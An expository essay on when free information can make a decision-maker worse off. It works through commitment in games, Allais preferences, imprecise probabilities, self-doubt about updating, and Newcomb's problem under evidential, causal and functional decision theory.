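Commitment works so generally here because a sender who already knows the state cares what the receiver believes only if those beliefs affect what the receiver will do. Once the receiver has committed to a rule for answering messages, her beliefs no longer affect how she answers. Each sender then responds to a given rule in the same way whatever the receiver has learned, so the receiver can choose the best rule after each finding, much as Savage's shopper chose how many grapes to buy.

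### Who can see the commitment?

The general argument assumes that others respond to the agent's policy, so they have to know what it is. A commitment does not help Player 2 if Player 1 never hears about it, because he will assume that she has either committed to the winning gamble or made no commitment.

He doesn't have to be certain of seeing her policy, however. Suppose he sees it with some probability, and otherwise guesses and plays B. If she sticks to her coin toss, she gets 2.5. If she secretly commits to the winning gamble instead, she gets 3 when he doesn't see it and 0.3 when he does. The switch stops being worthwhile once he has about a 19% chance of seeing it.

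A view that is sometimes wrong causes more trouble than one that is sometimes missing. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, review this problem using two firms that choose how much to produce. The leader chooses a moderate or a large output and the follower a moderate or a small one, with these payoffs, the leader's first:

| | Follower moderate | Follower small |
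|---|---|---|
| Leader moderate | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader large | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the follower can't see the leader's output, the leader does better with a moderate output whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and also chooses a moderate output, and they get 6 each. If the follower can see it, the leader chooses a large output and the follower's best response is a small one, so the leader gets 7 and the follower gets 2. The follower's information loss is 4. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015) write in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that such a follower, having seen the leader's output, "cannot credibly ignore it". If she could publicly bind herself beforehand to a moderate output whatever she saw, the leader would choose a moderate output too, and she would get 6 again.

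The leader's own advantage comes from a commitment, and Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that even slight noise can remove it. Suppose the follower reads the leader's output correctly 99 times in 100. If the leader were certain to choose the large output, the follower would know this in advance. On seeing a moderate output, she would conclude that she had misread it and still choose a small one. The leader could then get 10 by switching to a moderate output. The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises is therefore the one where both get 6, however slight the noise. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also report a result by Vardy (2004), in which the follower can see the output perfectly but has to pay a little to look. She won't pay to see something she is already sure of, so the leader's advantage disappears again.

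Several economists have since asked how general these results are. If the firms can randomise, the loss almost disappears in one equilibrium. With the same 99% accuracy, the leader chooses the large output 99.5% of the time and gets about 6.98, close to the full 7. The follower can't dismiss a moderate reading, because it is sometimes true.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that real followers are never completely certain what a leader will do, so they always have some reason to look. Suppose, for example, that one leader in a hundred always chooses a moderate output out of habit. A follower who sees a moderate output thinks she is equally likely to have misread it or to have met one of these leaders, and she does better by choosing a moderate output too. An ordinary leader then gets 6.97 from the large output and 6.04 from the moderate one, so it chooses the large one and its commitment works.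 This convincingly answers Bagwell's result as an objection to commitment in practice, but it does not help with commitments that nobody can observe even roughly.

People often establish a commitment by being seen to keep it many times. Conitzer studies this in security games, where a defender allocates guards and an attacker watches for a while before choosing a target. In one of his games, the defender's payoff is 2 without any commitment and 6.5 if the attacker can observe all her actions. To get 6.5, she has to choose randomly between two actions, one of which always gives her a higher payoff than the other. If the attacker can't tell them apart, she will always use the better one, and the attacker will expect that. She can still build a reputation for how often she uses each group of similar-looking actions, which gives her 3.5.

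If Player 2 has promised always to play L, anyone who sees her gamble even once knows that she has broken her promise. If she has promised to follow a coin toss, a single gamble is consistent with her promise, so Player 1 would have to watch many rounds or inspect the coin to check that she is keeping it. An informed Player 2 can therefore use commitment to recover a payoff of 2 more easily than to reach 2.5.

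### Committing too late

A firm that produces first commits irrevocably to its output, yet in the result by Gal-Or mentioned earlier, such a firm can be worse off for being informed. It commits only after learning, so its output reveals what it has learned.

Suppose the price of a good is 11 minus total output if demand is high and 9 minus total output if demand is low. High and low demand are equally likely, and production costs nothing. A leading firm chooses its output first, then a follower sees that output and chooses its own. If neither firm knows the demand, the leader produces 5, the follower produces 2.5, and the leader's expected profit is 12.5.

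If the follower knows that the leader knows demand, the leader wants the follower to think demand is low and produce less. When demand is low and the follower knows it, the leader's best output is 4.5. But a leader facing high demand could also produce 4.5, and would earn 19.1 instead of 15.1 if this misled the follower. So the follower won't take an output of 4.5 as proof of low demand. To convince the follower, a leader facing low demand has to cut its output to about 3.04, where a leader facing high demand would no longer gain by copying it. The leader's profits in this equilibrium average 12.09, less than it made when it didn't know demand.

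The leader would not have this problem if it could commit to a policy before learning the demand. If it publicly committed to producing 5.5 when demand is high and 4.5 when it is low, the follower could trust its output, and the leader's average profit would be about 12.63. Even committing to a constant output of 5 would bring the leader's average profit back to 12.5.

### When others object to the knowledge

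Commitment can't help if other people care only about whether someone has received the information, whatever she plans to do with it. Suppose the bookmaker from the racing example refuses bets from anyone who has spoken to the tipster, because his employer insists on it. Even if the gambler could prove that she will bet whatever the forecast was, he would still refuse, and she would lose her 5 cents of fun. The case is similar for the predictor who fills two boxes differently for people she expects to look out of the window, if she cares only about whether they look.

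One could reply that the tip is not free in this case, since the employer's rule works like a fine for hearing it. That seems fair, and such a fine is a cost of the knowledge in the ordinary sense. But the original bookmaker refused because of what he expected her to do with the tip. The penalty of being refused disappears when she shows that she won't exploit the tip, so it doesn't come from the knowledge itself.

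### Does the cure reveal the cause?

If commitment removes the loss, it doesn't follow that the lack of commitment power caused it. Open ignorance or secrecy would also have spared Player 2 her loss, so by the same reasoning we could blame knowledge or openness.

Commitment can also bring benefits unrelated to the loss. The leader in the output game gains 1 from a visible commitment, though it has learned nothing. An informed agent with commitment power might therefore do better than an ignorant one without it because commitment is valuable, even if her information harmed her. To rule this out, we have to compare two agents who both have commitment power, as the general argument does. In Osborne's game, the informed agent then gets up to 2.5 and the ignorant one gets 2.

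The loss neither requires knowledge nor follows from it, which is better evidence against blaming knowledge itself than the fact that commitment removes the loss. Player 2 gets 0.3 when she has the hidden machine and knows nothing. When she commits, she gets 2.5, even though she still has her knowledge and Player 1 knows she has it.

Ignorance can itself work as a commitment device, so the fact that it also prevents the loss is weaker evidence for blaming knowledge than it seems. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2002), in *Information Advantage in Cournot Oligopoly*, give an example of two firms with the same costs, of which only one knows the demand. The uninformed firm earns more (593.89 against 592.05) because it can't adjust its output to demand, so its rival has to adjust around it. The informed firm still gains from the information, since by the same figures each firm would earn only about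 591.72 if neither knew the demand, but its rival gains more. Player 2's ignorance has a similar effect in Osborne's game, where Player 1 can count on her to play L as long as she doesn't know which gamble will win.

But lacking commitment power isn't enough to cause a loss either. An ignorant Player 2 gets 2 with or without it. She loses only when she has an ability that Player 1 expects her to use and can't show him that she will use it sparingly. Learning the state gave her that ability, so comparing her position before and after, it is reasonable to say that the information caused the loss. Once she has the information, commitment power is the better remedy, because she can't unlearn the state or count on Player 1 being wrong about her.

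## Can information hurt someone who faces no other agent?

In Osborne's game, knowing the state hurts Player 2 only because Player 1 expects her to use what she knows. But philosophers and economists have also described people who decide alone, with nobody predicting them and nobody to deceive, and who would still do well to turn down free information. If these accounts are right, being predictable to others can't fully explain losses from information.

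### The Allais gambles

A lottery draws a whole number from 1 to 100. Ahmed and Salow consider four gambles on the result, with these prizes in millions of dollars:

| Number drawn | Chance | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 11 | 10% | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 12 to 100 | 89% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer a1 to a2 but a4 to a3, a pattern that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences. The second pair is the first pair with an extra million for any number above 11, and adding that million to both gambles can't change which has the higher expected utility.

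The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows both preferences. It starts from the value of a gamble's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. For a cautious person, the function might be the square of the probability. Suppose this person assigns a value of 0 to winning nothing, 1 to winning one million and 2 to winning five million. Then a4 is worth 1 to her, and a3 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so she prefers a4. She also prefers a1, which is worth 0.02, to a2, which is worth 0.0121.

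Suppose she has to choose between a3 and a4, and someone offers to tell her first, for free, whether the number is above 11. If it is, both gambles pay a million and she doesn't care which she has. If it isn't, a4 still pays a million, but a3 gives her ten chances in eleven of five million, which is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. She would therefore switch to a3 in the only case where her choice matters. Before she hears the answer, hearing it and then choosing amounts to taking a3, so she would rather take a4 without hearing it, and would pay a small sum to do so.

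In Ahmed and Salow's example, a government wants incomes to be equal as well as high, but if it sets taxes separately for each State, it ignores inequality between States. Similarly, someone who dislikes variation in what a gamble might pay leaves the other 89 possibilities out of the comparison once she knows that the number is 11 or lower.

If she could commit to taking a4 whatever she heard, the news would not harm her. It would not help her either, because she wants a4 in any case. The loss also depends on how she values gambles. Someone who valued the prizes the same way but maximised expected utility would value a3 at 1.09 and would have chosen it from the start.

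### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Whether she should refuse the news depends on how she ought to treat her own later choices. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, explain the usual answer with the story of Odysseus, who must sail past the sirens. He would most like to stay on board untied, but he knows that if he is untied, their song will make him jump into the sea. A naive chooser goes by the plan he likes best, ignores that he won't carry it out, and drowns. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will do later, treats it as fixed, and picks the best remaining option, as Odysseus does when he has himself tied to the mast.

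A naive person facing the Allais gambles thinks she can listen to the information and still take a4, so she listens and ends up with a3. A sophisticated person foresees that she would take a3 after listening, so she refuses to listen. The loss therefore doesn't come from anyone foreseeing the choice, since the naive person suffers it even though nobody foresaw what she would choose.

Edward McClennen defended a third approach, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser settles on a plan and carries it out, even if she would choose differently when facing the later decision afresh. She decides on a4, listens to the news, and takes a4 even if the number is 11 or lower, so she doesn't need to refuse the news or pay anyone to withhold it. Ahmed and Salow accept that the Allais case counts against Good's theorem only if rational people are sophisticated choosers.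 They note that McClennen denies that rational people are sophisticated choosers and that Buchak considers denying it.

The obvious objection is that once she hears that the number is 11 or lower, she values a3 at 1.65 and a4 at only 1, and only her earlier decision keeps her from choosing a3. Why should she stick to it? McClennen's view is at least more believable here than it would be for Odysseus, because the sirens drive him mad, while she is still able to take a4 and merely prefers not to.

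### Are these preferences irrational?

A defender of Good's theorem can reply that her preferences are at fault. They violate the independence axiom, which says that if two gambles pay the same in some event, your preference between them shouldn't depend on how much they pay in that event. Bradley and Steele explain that a sophisticated person who reverses a strict preference in this way will pay to avoid free information in some decision. Several writers have concluded that she must be irrational. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth cites Peter Wakker, who argued this in 1988, and reports that Buchak herself considers the avoidance of information a serious drawback of her theory.

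Ahmed and Salow set out several answers without endorsing any of them. One is that a person who pays a dollar to stay ignorant isn't necessarily wasting it. She would waste it only if she could have had a4 for free after hearing the news, and a sophisticated chooser knows that she wouldn't take it. Another is that rationality applies to a person at each moment and not to her life as a whole. Two rational prisoners can end up with an outcome that is worse for both, and on this view the same can happen to one person at two different times, even if she is rational at both.

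Buchak points out that even true evidence can mislead, moving someone's probabilities away from the truth and leading her to a worse bet. Expected utility theory implies that the likely benefit of learning always outweighs this danger. A theory designed for people who are more averse to risk may imply otherwise, so defending independence by assuming that free evidence is always welcome begs the question.

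The axiom has strange consequences of its own. Suppose each extra dollar matters less to someone than the last, and that however rich she is, she declines an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. If she maximises expected utility, she must also decline an even chance of winning a billion dollars or losing $1,000. I don't think anyone has shown that Allais's preferences are irrational. Either way, hearing the news hurts someone only if she has those preferences and can't commit to a4.

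### Staying ignorant to restrain oneself

Some people know that their preferences will change. Suppose someone expects to be offered a cigarette at a party tomorrow. Smoking it would give her 4 units of enjoyment and later do her 3, 6 or 18 units of harm, which she thinks are equally likely. Today she gives the harm its full weight, but at the party she will give it only half.

If she learns nothing more, the expected harm is 9. At the party she will count this as 4.5, which is more than 4, so she will decline. If she finds out the harm beforehand, she will decline only if it is 18. If it is 3, she will smoke and, by today's standards, be 1 unit better off. If it is 6, she will count it as 3 and smoke, which will leave her 2 units worse off by the same standards. On average the information makes her a third of a unit worse off, so today she would rather not have it.

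If she could commit to smoking only if the harm is 3, she would gain a third of a unit on average instead. Whether the information hurts or helps her depends on whether she can commit, as it does for Player 2 in Osborne's game.

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, model such a person as a series of selves who play a game with one another. She consumes something that affects her future welfare by an unknown amount, and she can freely learn more about that amount. If she can't commit to what she will later consume and learn, she may stop learning before she knows the amount. Carrillo and Mariotti find that every equilibrium in which she stops early is better for her selves than the one in which she learns everything.

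This person's later self acts on what she knows and wants when the time comes. This is enough to cause a loss if her earlier self wants something else and can't stop her. One could object that the later self is another agent, but unlike Player 1, she doesn't respond to a forecast of what the other will do.

People also use ignorance for the opposite purpose. *Strategic self-ignorance* describes an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58% of subjects chose to ignore free calorie information, and those at risk then ate significantly more. Its proposed explanation is that they wanted to avoid guilt. If knowing the calories would make the meal less pleasant, the information itself causes discomfort, as it does for Savage's sick man. The smoker expects no such discomfort and wants to stay ignorant because of what she would do with the answer.

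### When probabilities are imprecise

Good's theorem assumes that a person assigns a single probability to each possibility. Many philosophers think that a rational person with little evidence can have a range of probabilities instead. Bradley and Steele show how information can be unwelcome to such a person.

Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn and draws a marble from it. You can bet that it is black, winning 3 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. However the marbles are divided, the chance of black is one half, so the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.

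Before deciding, you can find out for free which urn the coin toss selected. Either urn might contain only black marbles, only white ones, or any mixture, so once you know which urn it is, your probability of black covers everything from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this dilation. The bet is now worth anything from −1 to 3.

If you follow Gamma-maximin, you choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest. Betting could be worth as little as −1 and not betting is worth 0, so you don't bet. You can foresee that finding out which urn it is will leave you with 0, while you can have a bet worth 1 if you don't find out, so you would pay anything less than 1 to avoid the information.

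Wheeler describes another example from Teddy Seidenfeld, which Wheeler and Arthur Paul Pedersen had presented earlier. Your probability that Germany will win the next World Cup is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. You must either pay 50 cents or take a bet involving a fair coin. The bet wins €1 if the coin lands heads and Germany wins, or if it lands tails and Germany doesn't, and otherwise it loses €1. Before you see the coin, the bet has an even chance of winning whatever Germany's prospects are, so its expected value is zero and you take it rather than pay. If you see heads, you win only if Germany does, so the bet's expected value could be as low as −80 cents. It could be just as low if you see tails. Under gamma-maximin you pay the 50 cents either way, so seeing a coin toss that has no bearing on the football costs you 50 cents for certain.

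Some people conclude from such cases that imprecise probabilities are irrational, but Bradley and Steele blame gamma-maximin. They prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an act only if some alternative is better according to every probability in your range. After you learn which urn it is, this rule allows you to bet or not to bet. Before you learn, it allows you to find out or to pay a small amount not to.

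They prove that this rule always permits finding out. They picture the range of probabilities as a committee, in which Mrs Black is sure that the black marbles are all in the first urn and Mr White is sure that they are all in the second. By Good's theorem, each member thinks that looking would be at least as good as not looking if that member made the later choice. The rule permits every act that some member thinks best, so the members can't all be certain that looking will turn out worse. But no member controls the later choice, so the rule also permits paying to stay ignorant.

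Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can do better, and that rationality requires only that you are never obliged to avoid free evidence. I find this only partly reassuring, because their rule also permits you to look and then decline the bet whichever urn it is. Every committee member agrees beforehand that looking and then declining is worth 0 and that betting without looking is worth 1. If you can commit to betting whichever urn it is, you can look and still have a bet worth 1. Commitment also solves the problem under gamma-maximin. In the World Cup example, you would commit to taking the bet whichever way the coin lands.

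### An unmarked clock

In Ahmed and Salow's clock example, looking at the clock leads to a sure loss even for someone with precise probabilities who maximises expected utility. The clock is unmarked and has a single hand, which can point in any of 60 evenly spaced directions. We can number these from 0 to 59. You can see only roughly where the hand points, so if it points at 53, you learn only that it points at 52, 53 or 54.

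For 60 cents, you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the number is odd or one that pays $1 if it is even. Before you look, each bet has an even chance of winning and an expected loss of 10 cents, so you buy neither. Suppose you look and the hand is at 53. Of the three numbers you can't rule out, two are even, so you think the even bet has a two in three chance of winning and is worth nearly 7 cents more than it costs. You buy it and lose your 60 cents, because 53 is odd. If the hand is at 52, two of the three numbers you can't rule out are odd, so you buy the odd bet and lose 60 cents again. You lose 60 cents wherever the hand is, and you know this before you look.

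You can't correct for this because you don't know exactly what your evidence is. If you knew it was "52, 53 or 54", you could work out that the hand was at 53, because only that position gives you this evidence. But you can't read the clock that precisely. The possible findings overlap, so they don't form the partition that the theorem needs.

Ahmed and Salow have a variant that addresses the objection that you could work out the answer by noticing which bet you were inclined to buy. Suppose you see the hand for slightly longer when it is at an odd number. The extra time is enough for you to read the hand exactly, but too short for you to notice. After looking, you always favour the odd bet, so you can't learn anything from your inclination. You win 40 cents if the number is odd and lose 60 if it is even, which is still an average loss of 10 cents.

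A more serious objection is that you would probably think the middle number likelier than its neighbours. If you were 80% sure of it, you would buy the right bet and gain by looking. Ahmed and Salow reply that looking can still hurt, at a suitable price, as long as you give each neighbour more than a 25% chance. This would be true of someone who is right about the exact position one time in three and never off by more than one. They don't claim that anyone's eyesight works like this, only that "look before you leap" isn't supposed to depend on such details.

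You can avoid the loss by binding yourself not to bet, but this only brings you back to 0, where you would have been without looking. In Osborne's game, a committed Player 2 can also profit from her knowledge, because she knows exactly what she has learned and can commit to an act for each finding. You can't do this with the clock. A friend who knew how you read clocks and saw you buy one bet could win 40 cents every time by buying the other.

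### Doubting one's own reasoning

A person who knows exactly what she has observed can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Skyrms pointed out that Good's theorem requires her to be sure she will update correctly, and Neth later argued that rational people shouldn't be sure of this. A stroke could impair her reasoning, for example, and psychologists have found many ways people reason badly about probabilities. Even someone who never makes these mistakes has good reason to assign them some probability.

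In Neth's first example, Ann knows that somebody will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. She knows the bet has an expected loss of 50 cents. But she thinks that if she sees the first toss, there is some probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% confident that the second toss will come out the other way. Then she would bet. Seeing the first toss can't help her, and it costs her ε/2 dollars in expectation.

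Information can hurt her even when it is relevant. In the second example, the coin has an unknown bias, and Ann thinks the second toss has a two in three chance of matching the first. She can choose between a moderate bet that wins or loses $1 and a reckless one that wins $2 or loses $10. If she sees the first toss and reasons well, she will make the moderate bet on a match, which is worth about 33 cents on average. If she overreacts and becomes 90% confident, she will make the reckless bet, which is worth −$2 on average. Seeing the toss is worth 10 cents to her if she has a 10% chance of overreacting. If the chance is 20%, seeing it costs her about 13 cents, and she should look away. She breaks even when the chance is one in seven.

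Neth proves that any doubt about one's own updating, however slight, makes information harmful in some possible decision. The proof assumes that the agent's mistakes aren't correlated with which act is best, because mistakes that were could lead to better choices. The result could explain why teachers prefer to mark papers without names. A teacher who knows that George got an A last time may give this too much weight. Patients may likewise decline a test because they fear that they or their doctors will overreact to the result. In *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, Neth (2023) adds that uncertainty about one's own updating can lead to a series of choices that guarantees a loss, and denies that this is always a sign of irrationality.

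These examples weaken the case against people with Allais's preferences. If expected utility theory sometimes requires people to refuse free information, its defenders can't object to a rival theory merely because it does too. But Ann avoids the information because she might make a mistake, while the person choosing between a3 and a4 avoids it even though she expects to make no mistake by her own standards.

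Commitment works better for Ann than for the person looking at the clock. Ann can see how the first toss landed, so she can commit to the moderate bet on a match. She then gets her 33 cents even if she reasons badly afterwards. Similarly, a teacher who could commit to a marking scheme would have less reason to hide the names.

### Spoiling the ending

Commitment has removed every loss so far, but it doesn't in an example Schwarz adapts from Bradley and Steele. You are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and you can first find out who the novel's villain is. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to you if you don't know and 3 if you do, and the biography is worth 6. You read the novel and get 10 if you don't find out, but you switch to the biography and get only 6 if you do.

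Committing to read the novel whatever you learned would give you only 3, and no policy gives you more than 6 once you know the ending. The general argument for commitment relied on the assumption that a constant policy is worth as much to an informed person as the same act is to an ignorant one, but here it is worth 7 less to the informed person.

Bradley and Steele reply that such information isn't free in Good's sense. Reading *Murder on the Orient Express* is a different experience if you already know who killed Mr Ratchett, so the information changes what the act of reading brings about. A reader of Schwarz's blog similarly suggested describing reading with that knowledge as a different act.

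Schwarz thinks the example shows a difference between supposing something and finding it out. If you merely suppose that the butler did it, you still expect to enjoy the novel, because you would enjoy it whoever the villain is, as long as you don't know. When you find out, you learn both that the butler did it and that you now know this, and the second fact spoils the book. So your beliefs after finding out differ from those you would get by conditionalising on "the butler did it" alone. We could add "and you know it" to each answer, but then the answers would no longer form a partition, because they would leave out the possibility that the butler did it and you don't know. Schwarz concludes that in realistic cases the answers to a question never form a partition.

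This is a good point about how to model learning, but the spoiler still hurts the reader. For most decisions, it doesn't matter that when you learn the answer, you also learn that you know it. For example, a gambler's hearing a tip about Red Rum doesn't change how fast the horse runs. It matters for the novel because knowing the ending changes what you get from reading.

A defender of the theorem could use the same reply to dismiss every counterexample by counting evidence as free only if you wouldn't pay to avoid it. But then the claim that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational would be empty. Bradley and Steele consider this definition and reject it because they find Good's own definition intuitive and applicable to many decision theories. By Good's definition, the news about the lottery and a look at the clock are both free, since a4 in the Allais case pays a million and the bets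 on the clock pay the same whether or not you have the information. The people in these two cases lose because they choose differently once they are informed, so they can protect themselves by fixing their choice beforehand. The reader of the spoiled novel can't protect herself this way, because she wants to read it without knowing the ending.

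## What changes when the choice is predicted?

In the examples of Allais's preferences and the bet on the clock, nobody predicts the agent's choice. If someone does predict it, and acts on the prediction before the agent learns anything, then how she would respond to a piece of news can affect how likely she is to receive it. The proof of Good's theorem doesn't account for this.

### Where the proof breaks

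On 31 August 2018, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor posted *VOI is Only Nonnegative When Information is Uncorrelated With Future Action* on the online forum LessWrong. VOI stands for value of information. The post's derivation starts from Good's proof, which compares two sums over the possible findings and uses the same probabilities P(e) in both.

With a predictor, the probability of a finding can depend on the agent's policy. Write P_f(e) for the probability of finding e if she follows policy f. Let g be the policy of doing whatever is best after each finding, and let a be the constant policy of doing a regardless. The two policies are worth

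Σ P_g(e) · V(g(e) | e) and Σ P_a(e) · V(a | e).

The choice g(e) is still at least as good as a after every finding. Good's proof then compares the weighted sums, which requires each finding to have the same weight in both. If the weights differ, g can do better than a after every finding and still do worse on average, because following g can make the good findings rare.

The forecast depends on what she will do, what she does depends on what she finds, and what she finds depends on the forecast. We therefore need probabilities for the findings that lead, through her acts and the forecast, back to the same probabilities. If the forecast varies continuously with the probabilities of her acts, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that every policy has at least one such set.

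### Newcomb's problem

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced philosophers to a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she forecast that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

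Suppose the agent sees inside the opaque box before she chooses, which gives her four possible policies. To value them, assume that the box is full with probability 0.99 if she is certain to take one box and 0.01 if she is certain to take both, and that this probability varies linearly in between.

| Policy | Probability that the box is full | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| One box whatever she sees | 0.99 | $990,000 |
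| Both boxes whatever she sees | 0.01 | $11,000 |
| One box if it is full, both if it is empty | 0.5 | $500,500 |
| Both boxes if it is full, one if it is empty | 0.5 | $500,500 |

If the box is full, taking both boxes gives her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gives her $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both is therefore the better act whatever she finds, yet always taking both is the worst of the four policies.

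The third policy shows why the circularity matters. Someone who takes one box if it is full, and both if it is empty, is exactly as likely to take one box as the box is to be full. Because the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, the only consistent value for this probability is one half. If the predictor never made mistakes, any probability would be consistent, because this agent would make any forecast come true.

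### A look inside the box

Whether the agent loses anything by looking depends on what she would have done without looking, and decision theorists disagree about that. Evidential decision theory values an act by the outcomes it is evidence for. If an evidential agent takes only the opaque box, that is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw her choice and filled the box, so she values the act at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. She values taking both at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes only the opaque box.

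Schwarz gives the agent the option of looking inside the opaque box before she chooses, which the predictor took into account. Once she has seen what is in the box, her choice is no longer evidence about its contents, so she will take both boxes whatever she sees. Both she and the predictor know this in advance. She therefore expects to get $11,000 if she looks, and she would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking.

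Suppose instead that the predictor doesn't know about the option and forecasts what the agent would do without looking. The box is then full 99 times in 100, the agent looks and takes both, and she expects 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. If the predictor does know about the look but the agent has bound herself to take one box, she expects $990,000. The pattern is close to the one in Osborne's game:

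| | Evidential agent in Newcomb's problem | Player 2 in Osborne's game |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | $990,000 | 2 |
| Informed, and the other party expects it | $11,000 | 0.3 |
| Informed, and the other party doesn't expect it | $991,000 | 3 |
| Informed and committed | $990,000 | up to 2.5 |

Commitment lets Player 2 profit from her knowledge, but it only restores what the evidential agent had at the start. Player 1 tolerates some gambling, but the predictor tolerates none. Each percentage point that the agent adds to her probability of taking both boxes earns her $10 and costs her $9,800.

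Schwarz uses the example to show that Good's proof relies on a shortcut formula for the value of looking, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the agent is convinced she will decline to look and will take one box, so she thinks the box is almost certainly full. The formula weights her payoff after each finding by her present probability for that finding. If the predictor is 99% accurate, this makes looking worth $991,000. That figure is right if the predictor failed to foresee the look, but $980,000 too high if the predictor foresaw it.

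One could object that the look isn't free, and Schwarz grants that the objection has some merit. In evidential theory, the states of the world can be "the forecast was right" and "the forecast was wrong", because the agent's choice doesn't affect their probabilities. If the forecast was right, taking both boxes pays $1,000, but it can't pay that once she has seen a million dollars in the box. Described this way, looking changes what an act is worth in a given state. However, opening the lid changes neither what is in the box nor what she would get by taking it, so the look is free in the ordinary sense that Good had in mind.

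### The agent who takes both boxes anyway

Causal decision theory values an act by what it would cause. The contents of the opaque box are already settled, so taking both boxes brings a causal agent $1,000 more than taking one, however likely she thinks it is that the opaque box is full. She therefore takes both without looking. If she thinks the predictor probably foresaw this, she expects $11,000.

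She also expects $11,000 if she looks. The information is useless to her but does her no harm, so her low payoff isn't an information loss. She is in the same position as Player 2 with the sealed envelope, who gains nothing by leaving it shut. But when Player 1 watches Player 2 learn the state, her learning causes him to change his act, so a causal agent would refuse to learn, just as an evidential one would.

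The causal agent in Newcomb's problem suffers from a lack of commitment power. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering her a contract that binds her to take one box and goes into effect before the predictor makes her forecast. She would accept, because signing would cause the predictor to fill the box and raise her own expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000. She would refuse the same contract after the forecast, because she would see it as giving up $1,000. The evidential agent would sign at any time before she looked in the box. So commitment power can be worth $979,000 to either agent, but only the evidential agent can get the same benefit by staying ignorant.

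Causal theorists use the evidential agent's aversion to looking as an argument against her. If a friend had seen inside the box, she would advise you to take both boxes whatever she saw, and you know this without asking. Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection*, finds this argument persuasive. It relies on the principle that if you prefer one act to another given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer it when you don't know the answer. The evidential agent violates this principle, which is why she would pay the friend to keep quiet.

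In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Arif Ahmed gives a counterexample to the principle, which Schwarz retells. You can spend your money on a suit of armour for tomorrow's battle or on drink. You think the armour would greatly improve your chances, so you should buy it. But before you choose, a time-traveller tells you whether you will survive. Ahmed argues that if you will die, armour is a waste of money, and if you will live, you don't need it. If you reasoned this way, you would have good cause to avoid the time-traveller. Suppose people survive nine times in ten with armour and five times in ten without it. You will go without armour whatever the time-traveller says, so hearing the truth lowers your chance of survival, as you judge it beforehand, from 90% to 50%.

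Schwarz isn't convinced that armour becomes pointless once you hear that you will die. If you buy drink instead, you should think it quite likely that the armour would have stopped the blow that kills you, which is a reason to regret the decision. He suspects that intuitions about the armour will divide as they do about Newcomb's problem. If so, the example will persuade only those who already take one box.

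A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit separates the two kinds of agent in the same way. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. An evidential or causal agent in her place would see no reason to pay after reaching the city. The driver can tell this in advance, so usually leaves such an agent behind.

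Suppose, though, that she had to decide whether to pay without knowing where she was, and the payment would go through only if she had reached the city. For the evidential agent, deciding to pay would be good evidence that the driver had picked her up. If we count death as 0 and rescue as $1,000,000, paying would be worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and not paying 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. She would pay, so finding out that she is in the city causes an information loss. The causal agent still wouldn't pay, because whether she is rescued is already settled and paying can't change it. Not knowing where she is doesn't help her, but both agents would survive if they could bind themselves to pay while still in the desert.

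### Paying for a blindfold

Some people take one box because they see a benefit in committing to it, rather than because their choice is evidence of what the box contains. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that many of his undergraduates who favoured one box agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported taking one box if both boxes were transparent, where evidential theory recommends taking both. They argued that committing to one box would make the predictor likely to put the million in.

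Yudkowsky and Soares defend taking one box there too. Under functional decision theory, which they propose, an agent treats her choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor has modelled, and asks which output would have the best results. They see this as a way for her to act as she would have committed to act, without having to make the commitment. This leaves open whether the theory can replace a commitment device.

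They call it a commonplace of economic theory that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. Yet an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into the transparent box. They find this alarming because information is a tool, and someone who expects it to mislead her can disregard it. They claim that a follower of functional decision theory never assigns negative value to information, because she always acts as she would have committed herself to act.

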